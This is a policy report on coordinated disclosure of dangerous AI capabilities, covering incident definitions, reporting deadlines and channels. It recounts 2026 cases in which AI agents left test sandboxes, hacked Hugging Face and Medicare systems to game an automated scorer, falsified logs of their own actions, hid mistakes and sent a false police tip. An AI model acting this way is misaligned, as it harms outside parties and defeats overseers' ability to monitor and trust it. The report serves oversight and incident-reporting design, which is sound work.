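# Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Design of Reporting Units Independent of Regulators

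## What is reported, who reports it and who needs to know

Coordinated disclosure of dual-use AI capabilities means reporting dangerous discoveries about AI models first to a central body, then to people who can reduce the danger, and only then to the public. A dual-use capability is something an AI model can do that could seriously threaten public safety or security but may also help defend against such threats. For instance, a model that finds security holes in hospital software is useful to both a criminal gang and the hospital's own engineers, and the harm depends largely on which of them uses it first.

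The reporting unit is the central body that receives reports, assesses them and passes them on. Some proposals call it a coordinator or a clearinghouse. The finder is whoever first notices the problem, and may be a developer, a hired evaluator, an outside researcher or an employee. A defender is any agency, company or other body that can reduce the harm once warned.

Much of the argument over reporting units is about their relation to regulators, the public bodies that can order a firm to change its conduct or seek penalties against it. A developer that reports a dangerous finding to its regulator may be handing over evidence against itself, which is a reason to put the reporting unit outside the regulator. But firms may find it easy to ignore a unit that has no power over them.

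### Four kinds of report

A capability report describes what a model could do. In 2026, the trade publication TechTarget gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example of a model that can find and exploit software flaws autonomously. A developer that sees such an ability emerge in testing has something to report even though nothing has gone wrong and nobody has broken a rule. The people who run the vulnerable software most need to know, and they need to know before someone hostile has a similar model.

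An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit that someone had set for it. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, describe how OpenAI's security researchers ran an evaluation without enough safeguards in the summer of 2026, and their models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Developers then found similar incidents at other firms, which no one had previously discovered or disclosed. Laws set different thresholds for reporting such incidents. Zaheed Kara writes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief of September 2026, that OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union, while officials in California said the event did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

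Three US agencies have since published their own definition in voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies are the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), and they use "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI. They define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and thereby compromises the policies, controls or security measures its operator imposed. The definition does not require harm to an outsider.

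That omission matters in practice. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was asked during testing to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy would not load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's site and submitted that instead. It filed 20 visa applications in May and August 2026, all of them incomplete. The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. A law that counted only harm would have missed this episode, but it looks like an incident under the agencies' definition because the model acted on a live government system without instructions to do so.

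A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Suppose a network filter had stopped Anthropic's model as it tried to reach the State Department. The test would have had the same weakness, but no outsider would have noticed. Reporting near misses therefore depends heavily on people inside the firm, because often nobody else can know about them. Other developers with similar test arrangements have the most to gain from these reports.

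An external threat is an outside party's attempt to steal, copy, manipulate or misuse a model. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page, hoping the agent will obey them. NIST, NSA and CISA treat whatever the agent then does as instructed, because an adversary gave the instruction, so they do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident. The boundary is not quite settled even within the US government. When NIST announced its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), it put attacks that target AI systems in one group and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions in another, which separates misuse from theft and manipulation. In practice, a reporting unit needs to know who must act. An attack on one developer is a warning to its competitors, who may be next, and is often a matter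 for the police or intelligence services as well.

A single event can fall under several of these headings. The breach of Hugging Face was an incident for OpenAI. For Hugging Face, it was an ordinary cybersecurity incident except that AI models carried it out. It was also evidence of a capability, since it showed that the models could get into a working company's systems. A unit that filed it only under "incident" would not have informed the defenders who needed to know what the models could do.

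### Why a capability is harder to disclose than a software flaw

Coordinated disclosure comes from computer security, where it is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser, for example, reports it privately to the company that makes the browser. The two agree on an embargo, a period in which the researcher keeps the flaw secret while the company writes a correction (a patch) and sends it to users. The researcher publishes the flaw when the embargo ends, which lets other engineers learn from it and gives the company a reason to fix it promptly. If many companies' products contain the same faulty code, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can find the companies and keep them to one timetable. The arrangement works because somebody owns the code and can repair it, and because the repair makes publication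 mostly harmless.

A dangerous capability often has no patch. A developer can restrict who uses its model, delay the release or withdraw the model. But a model uses the same skill to find flaws for attackers and for the engineers who will fix them, so removing only the harmful use is hard.

The first developer also doesn't control the capability the way a software company controls its code. Others may reach the same result soon afterwards without any leak or theft, because the cost of training a model of a given power falls over time. Researchers find some capabilities in models that are already public and that no company can recall. For example, Matias and Zhang report that in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available AI models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads from device to device.

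The remedy may therefore lie well outside the AI industry. Joe O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a June 2024 proposal published by a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Academics test a biological design tool before its release and discover that it has become markedly better at producing workable designs for viruses. Controls on access to the tool would help, but forecasters in the scenario expect a much wider set of people to have something similar within six to twelve months. In that time, companies that make DNA to order would need better ways to screen orders, and health agencies would need to make early progress on vaccines and antibodies. These measures would make society less vulnerable without changing the tool itself.

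### The 2024 proposal

O'Brien and colleagues built their system around three roles. Finders send evidence of a capability to a coordinator. The coordinator triages the reports, sorting them by urgency and deciding who must see each one, and passes the noteworthy ones to defenders. Defenders include government agencies responsible for a particular risk, AI companies, and others such as cloud computing providers and DNA manufacturers. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues preferred a coordinator inside the US government, where they saw several places it could sit, and kept a non-governmental one as a fallback. They also meant the central channel as a minimum, so a company that already knew the right official at the health department could still contact that person directly.

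The design came out of desk research followed by interviews with 66 experts from governments, AI companies, think tanks, universities and firms that test models. Seven of them took part in an opening workshop, after which the researchers switched to individual interviews. They revised the scheme as interviewees criticised it, and the final gaps and recommendations differed substantially from the original ones. The interviews are good evidence about what discouraged people from reporting in 2024, because many of the interviewees would have had to make reports or act on them. They are much weaker evidence that the scheme would work, because nobody had run such a system for AI and interviewees could only say what they expected.

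O'Brien and colleagues sorted the obstacles into four gaps. The earliest was the evaluation gap. Tests for dangerous capabilities were unreliable, a test written for one company's model often did not work on another's, and experts had not agreed on how much of a capability was too much. They did not try to close this gap but assumed that testing would improve. That is a large assumption, because a disclosure system cannot report a capability that nobody has noticed.

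Companies, researchers and employees all had reasons not to report dual-use capabilities. Companies feared that government offices would leak their trade secrets. A researcher whose questions drew nuclear secrets out of a model might commit a crime by receiving the answer, and confirming some other capabilities could also mean breaking the law. Employees had often signed non-disclosure agreements and had no whistleblower protection that covered their situation. Even if someone was willing to take these risks, no office existed to receive voluntary reports.

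Even when information reached the government, there was a gap in coordination. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, collected mandatory reports from developers but could not distribute them widely to other agencies. Companies were also reluctant to share test results with each other, partly because they were unsure whether competition law allowed it. The last gap was in defence. The government had agencies for biological and cyber threats, but no agency was clearly responsible for a model that deceived its overseers or acted on its own initiative.

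Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) explained in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a shorter version for the Federation of American Scientists, that they concentrated on capabilities because a capability report can help prevent an incident, whereas an incident report arrives afterwards. They also thought information about vulnerabilities and hostile actors was important, but expected that existing channels might be able to carry it. The argument for early warning still holds, but the events of 2026 weakened the distinction between capability and incident reports by showing that developers may learn what a model can do from an incident it causes.

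A private warning is useful only if it gives defenders a head start, and O'Brien and colleagues held that this requires at least one of two conditions: either hostile actors do not yet know the capability exists, or they cannot get hold of a model that has it. Awareness can spread through espionage, a leak or an enthusiastic post on social media. Access can spread through theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), careless permissions inside a company, a premature public release, or another developer catching up.

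The Toronto worm is an awkward case by this standard. Anyone could already obtain the models, so the only obstacle for an attacker was not knowing what they could do, and publication removed it. A private warning beforehand could have given defenders some time, but only until the researchers published or someone else had the same idea. The proposal fits much better when a developer finds a capability in an unreleased model that it guards closely.

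### The reporting duties that disappeared

The 2024 proposal built on reporting duties that no longer exist. O'Brien and colleagues thought the legal basis of those duties might prove weak and asked Congress to put a stronger system into law. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that might have dangerous capabilities. Companies had to give the government continuing information on their training activities and the security around them, the ownership and protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour (Federal Register, 2023). Until the standards institute issued guidance on such tests, companies had to include any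 results on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and on self-replication.

Until the Commerce Department could set better criteria, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The amount of computation is a crude measure of danger, but a company can know it before testing the model.

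Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that allows the government to gather information about the industries that supply national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, and in September it proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have made the reports quarterly. Kraprayoon and colleagues had warned in June 2024 that a new administration might overturn the reporting duties or that a court might reject this use of the Act. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memoranda.

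The roles of finder, coordinator and defender did not depend on the order and remain without it, but the supply of reports is no longer guaranteed. The nearest federal successor, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, is voluntary and mostly concerns cybersecurity. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service explain in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that developers may give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it, and that agencies are to set up a clearinghouse for AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. They also point out that major developers could decline to take part, and that the Treasury, the lead agency for the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested money for it for 2027.

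Pressure for something firmer grew in the autumn. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, Hoefer writes, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. Whoever designs such a process, in Washington or elsewhere, has a series of decisions to make, and it helps to take them in order because the early answers narrow the later ones:

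1. What developers and others must report, and how soon. A duty that covers only serious harm will miss most capabilities and every near miss, while a very broad one may bury the unit in paper.
2. Which channels to open. A developer, an outside researcher, an employee and the victim of an attempted theft run different risks when they come forward.
3. Whether to separate the unit from the regulator. Aviation, medicine, nuclear power and cybersecurity all have experience that bears on this.
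4. Where the unit should sit, whether in an existing agency, in a new one or outside government.
5. Which legal protections to write. These include use limits, which stop officials from using a report for enforcement or other named purposes, and safe harbours, which protect people who report under stated conditions from specified legal consequences.
6. How the unit should assess a report, which defenders it should warn and in what order, and when the embargo should end.

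## Deciding what must be reported and how soon

A reporting rule needs a trigger, which is the event that creates the duty to report, and a deadline. For AI, the trigger can be harm that has occurred, a limit that a model has crossed, or a dangerous capability that a model has reached or is approaching. Harm is the easiest to prove but the last to appear. Capabilities give the earliest warning, though competent testers may disagree about whether a model has them.

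US federal law has no general duty of any of these kinds. The Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that developers instead follow rules that apply to companies generally. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear obligation to tell the public if neither investors nor personal data are affected. The states and the European Union have gone further, mostly using harm as the trigger for reporting.

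### Harm done

California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident". The statute, in the copy that the online archive AGORA keeps as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
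2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if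 a person did it.

Only the fourth kind of critical safety incident can occur before someone comes to harm. So if a foreign intelligence service copied all the weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to file an incident report with California unless someone died or was injured as a result, and by then a warning to other developers would be of little use.

The developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The first report can be short, but it must give the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later.

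New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident as California, and no case of an AI agent breaking out of its limits has clearly met that definition so far. The shorter deadline will not speed up reporting of such cases if they fall outside the definition.

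The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Fischer and Presta's list of the harms that count includes death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. This is a much lower threshold than 50 casualties or $1 billion, but harm is still what triggers a report. Non-binding guidance from the European Commission also counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, which would widen the duty considerably. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models adds detail on how developers can meet the duty.

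### A limit crossed

The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA identify an incident by what the model did, then use damage to assess severity. They define a "super intelligence control incident" in terms of "significant uninstructed actions", including those that compromise the operator's implicit policies as well as explicit ones. Covering implicit policies matters because nobody can write down everything an agent must not do. The definition applies during development and evaluation as well as ordinary use. It also extends beyond computer security, with examples that include unauthorised financial transactions, contact with outsiders and the movement of physical machinery.

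They count an event as a control near miss if it "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming a control incident. Imminent risks are fairly easy to recognise, but reasonably foreseeable ones are harder to identify because almost any long test of a capable agent on a networked computer carries some foreseeable risk of trouble. Given identical logs, one laboratory could send in one report and another could send in fifty, and both could defend their choice.

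"Significant" is just as open to interpretation. The agencies tell each developer to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list incident severity scores among the areas for future work. The practices are also voluntary, so a developer can report nothing without breaking any rule.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, combines this trigger with harm. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the bill's reporting list includes ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a loss-of-control scenario, and a model that hides its capabilities or actions from monitoring. But an event counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", which is where most of the known events of 2026 took place.

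### A capability reached or approached

A model can be dangerous even when it does exactly what its operator tells it. Rules that require a report only after harm or a crossed limit would give no warning about such a model before somebody misused it.

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) offers a way to define an earlier trigger. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, starts from the "red lines" at which a model's risk becomes unacceptable. Precursory capabilities are smaller "but for" skills, without which a model could not do something of high impact. Apollo arranges them in zones that run from basic abilities up to the red line.

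Suppose the red line is a model that can carry out a whole cyberattack alone. Two of the precursors might be finding flaws in unfamiliar software and keeping to a plan for many hours. A developer that identified either skill in a model would report it immediately, before releasing the model, to a government AI safety institute or a similar body, such as the EU's AI Office. The closer the skill was to the red line, the more tightly the institute would guard the report, and the institute could classify the report if necessary. Institutes in different countries would alert each other when a model reached a precursor, as long as the recipient could keep the information secure.

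The zones would give defenders more time by showing them how quickly a model was approaching the red line. A developer that reports only at that point tells them about a danger that already exists.

The "but for" claim is hard to establish. Testers have to know which skills are necessary, and a model may reach the same result by a route nobody anticipated. A developer can then report every listed precursor and still be surprised by the dangerous capability. Apollo suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lead work toward a preliminary consensus, with standards bodies possibly taking over later. That seems a sensible start, but it gives the companies that will have to report the first say on what they report.

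For now, capability reports are voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes formal incident reporting from information sharing, in which a developer may brief officials on a new capability informally and by mutual agreement. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information with each other about exploitable flaws, threats of unauthorised access or manipulation, and "capabilities of concern". The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, notes that it is unclear how the companies have implemented or used the agreement.

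Two provisions of SB 53 come close to a duty to report capabilities. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. But developers define the thresholds, and a discovery made the day after one summary can wait for the next. The legislature says in its findings that incident reporting helps the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, but its definition of an incident refers to capabilities only through the harm or deception that may follow from them.

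### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, some of which may have no solution. It ran the models as agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access. It had also reduced the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of what followed to a research model that the company never meant to release. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, also with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

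Signs appeared well before July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message that an agent left for other agents to 12 May, during a training run, and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the service and reported one flaw to the software's maker. But the leaders handling the incident did not realise that agents had been using the service as a message board, and the tests resumed.

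By 8 July the agents had both internet access and a message board again. On 11 July they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server to administrative access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters, and over the following days they took private data and credentials.

The best outside evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated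 scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale.

METR took no payment for the work, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI set the period that the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions. But the investigation did not cover the May warnings or OpenAI's own response, so nobody has independently checked the company's account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when.

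Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to unusual internal activity. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, compared notes with Hugging Face and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI had gone a week without knowing what its agents had done.

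The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Hugging Face had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models, datasets or software supply chain.

### How the definitions apply

The other test case is the Anthropic model that submitted real visa applications in May and August instead of practice ones. Hoefer points out that nobody had hacked the model and that this was not a conventional intrusion into the department's systems. Anthropic disclosed the episode in October, along with several other unintended actions by its models. The table gives official positions or, if there are none, an interpretation of the definitions.

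| Definition | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, critical safety incident | No, according to state officials | No |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Probably not | No |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Unclear | Probably not |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Probably not, because it arose in a test | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Federal control incident (voluntary) | Yes | Very likely |
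| Apollo's precursory capabilities (proposal) | Yes | Probably not |

The California officials' answer is open to dispute. Nobody died or was injured, so only the provision on deception could have applied. The agents did try to falsify their records, and the exception for evaluations might not have helped OpenAI, because the test was designed to bring out hacking skills, not deception. The question would then be whether the episode showed a "materially increased" risk of a catastrophe on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A lawyer could argue either side, and OpenAI itself has called the event a "warning shot".

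In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office, which has since opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta still consider it unclear whether the company had to report, because the breach caused none of the listed harms and the guidance on cybersecurity breaches is not binding.

The Kill Switch bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach as an example when they introduced the bill, but the draft is dated 13 July, three days before anyone announced the breach. That may explain why the bill, which makes an exception for structured testing, would probably not cover the breach.

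The visa applications would be reportable under the control trigger but not the capability trigger, because filling in a government form is not a dangerous skill. The episode matters because the test allowed a model to leave a practice environment and act on a real one, which apparently happened in two separate months. A rule based on capabilities alone would miss failures of this kind.

### When the clock starts

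The events of 2026 suggest that when a reporting deadline starts matters more than whether it is 15 days, 72 hours or 24 hours, which is what most of the argument has been about. SB 53's deadlines run from discovery. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 20 July, it went public a day later, well within 15 days or 72 hours and close to the 24-hour limit. But the attack had moved through Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours, and OpenAI did not know about it until at least a week later, so no deadline that starts at discovery could have helped.

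The unintended internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May looks like a control incident under the federal definition, or at least a near miss. A 15-day rule covering such events would have required a report by about mid-June, nearly four weeks before the attack. That report might not have prevented anything, since OpenAI's own incident leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board in July, and an official reading a short notice in June could have missed it too. But the reporting unit might have received similar notices from other developers, and it could have asked questions that nobody at OpenAI was asking.

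Hoefer describes another case in which detection was slow. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. The company detected it in late September and told the department in early October, and the police complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. A reporting period that begins at discovery would have started only after most of that time had passed. Such a rule also favors companies that monitor their models poorly, because they discover less and so have less to report. To address part of this problem, GovAI recommends in its September 2026 policy brief that the rules specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to attribute actions to a particular agent.

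A deadline does help when a company knows about an incident but delays reporting it. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Australia's Medicare system, it took a month to tell the government, and then did so through a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting for its investigation to finish.

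Preliminary findings will sometimes be wrong. When OpenAI (2026) first acknowledged the Hugging Face breach, it said its models had been after the test's solutions, but METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI also referred to a "pre-release model", then clarified a week later that this was a research prototype it had never planned to release. Neither error would have stopped a defender from acting on the statement. A rule can therefore require a brief early notice and allow corrections, as SB 53 already does, without requiring a full explanation within days.

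### Broad, narrow or two-tier

The argument for a broad trigger is that narrow ones have so far produced very little. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. By that standard, the law's incident definition is failing, because it did not require a report on the year's best-documented loss of control. From 2027 the state must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which may contain hardly anything unless something much worse happens. Ziosi and colleagues say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

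GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The second extension would change little in California on its own, because SB 53 already covers internal use when the harm is great enough. The near-miss extension matters more there because it would remove the requirement that harm occur. In a law like the Kill Switch bill, which exempts structured testing, the second extension would matter more.

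*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition of "incident" that includes near misses as well as events that caused harm, and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. The study compares nine safety-critical industries and draws design questions from them, including near-miss reporting and the division between mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels.

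A serious objection to broad triggers is that they would produce too much noise. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The Hugging Face breach alone left METR with over a thousand very long transcripts, and it had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. A reporting unit with a small staff could not do this for every event. The rule would at least have to require only one report per underlying failure, since a failure involving 700 agents might otherwise lead to 700 separate reports.

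Companies also have a reason beyond paperwork to prefer narrow rules, because a report records what went wrong and could expose them to penalties. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer with a broad duty to report might look less hard for near misses, so GovAI pairs its proposals with a trial of safe harbours.

A two-tier reporting rule would keep the broad trigger but require fast reports only where speed helps someone. METR has suggested a similar approach for companies' own investigations, in which companies would systematically log all incidents of misbehaviour and examine the most serious in depth, preferably with independent researchers.

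The upper tier would require a short notice within 24 to 72 hours. It would cover serious harm or an imminent risk of it, theft of model weights even if no one has been hurt, and any case where an agent gains unauthorised access to an outsider's system or takes an uninstructed action on one. It would also cover a capability that crosses a developer's highest danger threshold, because defenders may already be running out of time. Both test cases would belong in this tier. The visa applications did little damage, but only the State Department could find and discard them, and it could not do so until someone told it about them.

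The lower tier would be a regular log of near misses, contained control incidents and precursory capabilities, with a few standard lines on each. Developers would keep the underlying records in case the unit asked for them. The unit would need the power to move an entry into the upper tier, because a company wanting to avoid attention would be tempted to file everything in the log. The unit could also look for the same failure at several companies, which no single developer can do.

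Such a log could start from California's quarterly summaries, but three months is too long an interval. A log covering April to June would have reached the unit in early July at the earliest, when OpenAI was already rebuilding its service and preparing to restart the tests. A monthly log would have delivered the May entry in June, leaving several weeks to ask about it.

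## Opening channels for developers, outside researchers, employees and threat reports

A 72-hour deadline achieves little if the person with the information does not know where to send it or expects to be sued or fired for sending it. Developers, hired testers, unpaid researchers, employees and cloud companies each see a different part of what a model does and have different reasons to keep quiet, so a single general inbox would serve few of them well.

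### Developers

Developers have the logs, know how they trained the model and can test versions that nobody outside has seen. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed sharing different parts of this knowledge with different recipients. Details of training runs and planned uses would go only to governments, because they are commercially sensitive. Test results, near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards would go to governments, independent experts and other developers that contributed their own reports. They concede that the categories overlap, since a technique for aligning a model may also contribute to its capabilities.

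In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that few developers had promised to share information with a government. Anthropic had said it would notify a US government body if a model needed more protection than ASL-2, a level on the company's own scale of safeguards. Google DeepMind said only that it would "aim to" share information about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI, and it found no framework at any of the five companies for reporting serious incidents.

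OpenAI has since published a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, describes six incident reports released with it, in which agents made up data, moved files onto the public internet and hid mistakes from the people in charge of them. Publishing such accounts is useful, but attackers can read them as soon as defenders can, and nobody in particular has to act on them.

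Even a developer that wants to warn someone privately needs an address for such warnings, as the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal shows. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays in reporting it from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. An OpenAI agent got into the portal on 19 June, Australian time. The company's security team had documented this internally by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. It used an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

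An agreed channel could have removed much of the five- or six-week delay after OpenAI found the breach, though it would not have shortened the nearly eight weeks OpenAI took to find it. OpenAI also had a chance to pass on the news in person. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarises the press coverage, acting prime minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the breach.

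OpenAI also told the affected agencies piecemeal. The Victorian health department heard on 10 September, the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. OpenAI said the institute's case did not meet its disclosure thresholds because the access seemed consistent with public access. Bot Mutiny notes that the company has not said what those thresholds are. A central unit could have received one report covering all four agencies and judged which of them needed to know. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offered to work with the country on how developers and governments should disclose such events. Its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had brought in new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches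 but avoids full public glare*).

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or make purchases, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms. On 18 July, it reached the department's page on unsolved murders and claimed to have seen someone matching a description. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

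Detection took 72 days, and the warning came nine days later. A better channel could have shortened only the nine days, though even that is a long time if detectives are following a false lead. In this case they weren't, because the department's system had luckily marked the tip as spam. But a genuine warning from an AI company could also be marked as spam if it came through a public form. The unit therefore needs a named contact at each large public body and a way for that contact to confirm that a message is real.

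Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that Anthropic also notified the White House, which by then required disclosure of such incidents. Notifying the White House does not by itself warn a city police department.

### Contracted evaluators

Developers hire outside firms to test their models, often before release. These evaluators may see a dangerous capability before almost anyone else, and a firm with several clients can notice when they share a problem. But evaluators usually sign non-disclosure agreements, and a firm that embarrasses a client may not be hired again. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests unreleased models for many developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables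 for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act.

The Gemini intrusions show how responsibility can be left unclear between a developer and its evaluator. In May 2026 the security firm Irregular was testing Google's Gemini models in a hacking exercise. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the firm had apparently misconfigured the test, and the models got onto the open web and into the servers of three companies. They reportedly retrieved no information. The public learned of the intrusions only in September, when The Wall Street Journal reported them and Google then confirmed the details. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026).

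Google could regard the Gemini case as the evaluator's mistake, and the evaluator could regard disclosure as its client's decision. A rule that binds only developers would not require the evaluator to report. Anthropic had a similar problem. ABC News notes that Claude models reached the internet from, or while working with, a third party's test environment and broke into three organisations' systems. If someone had reported the Gemini case promptly, a reporting unit could have told every developer to check the internet connections of its hacking tests, perhaps before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

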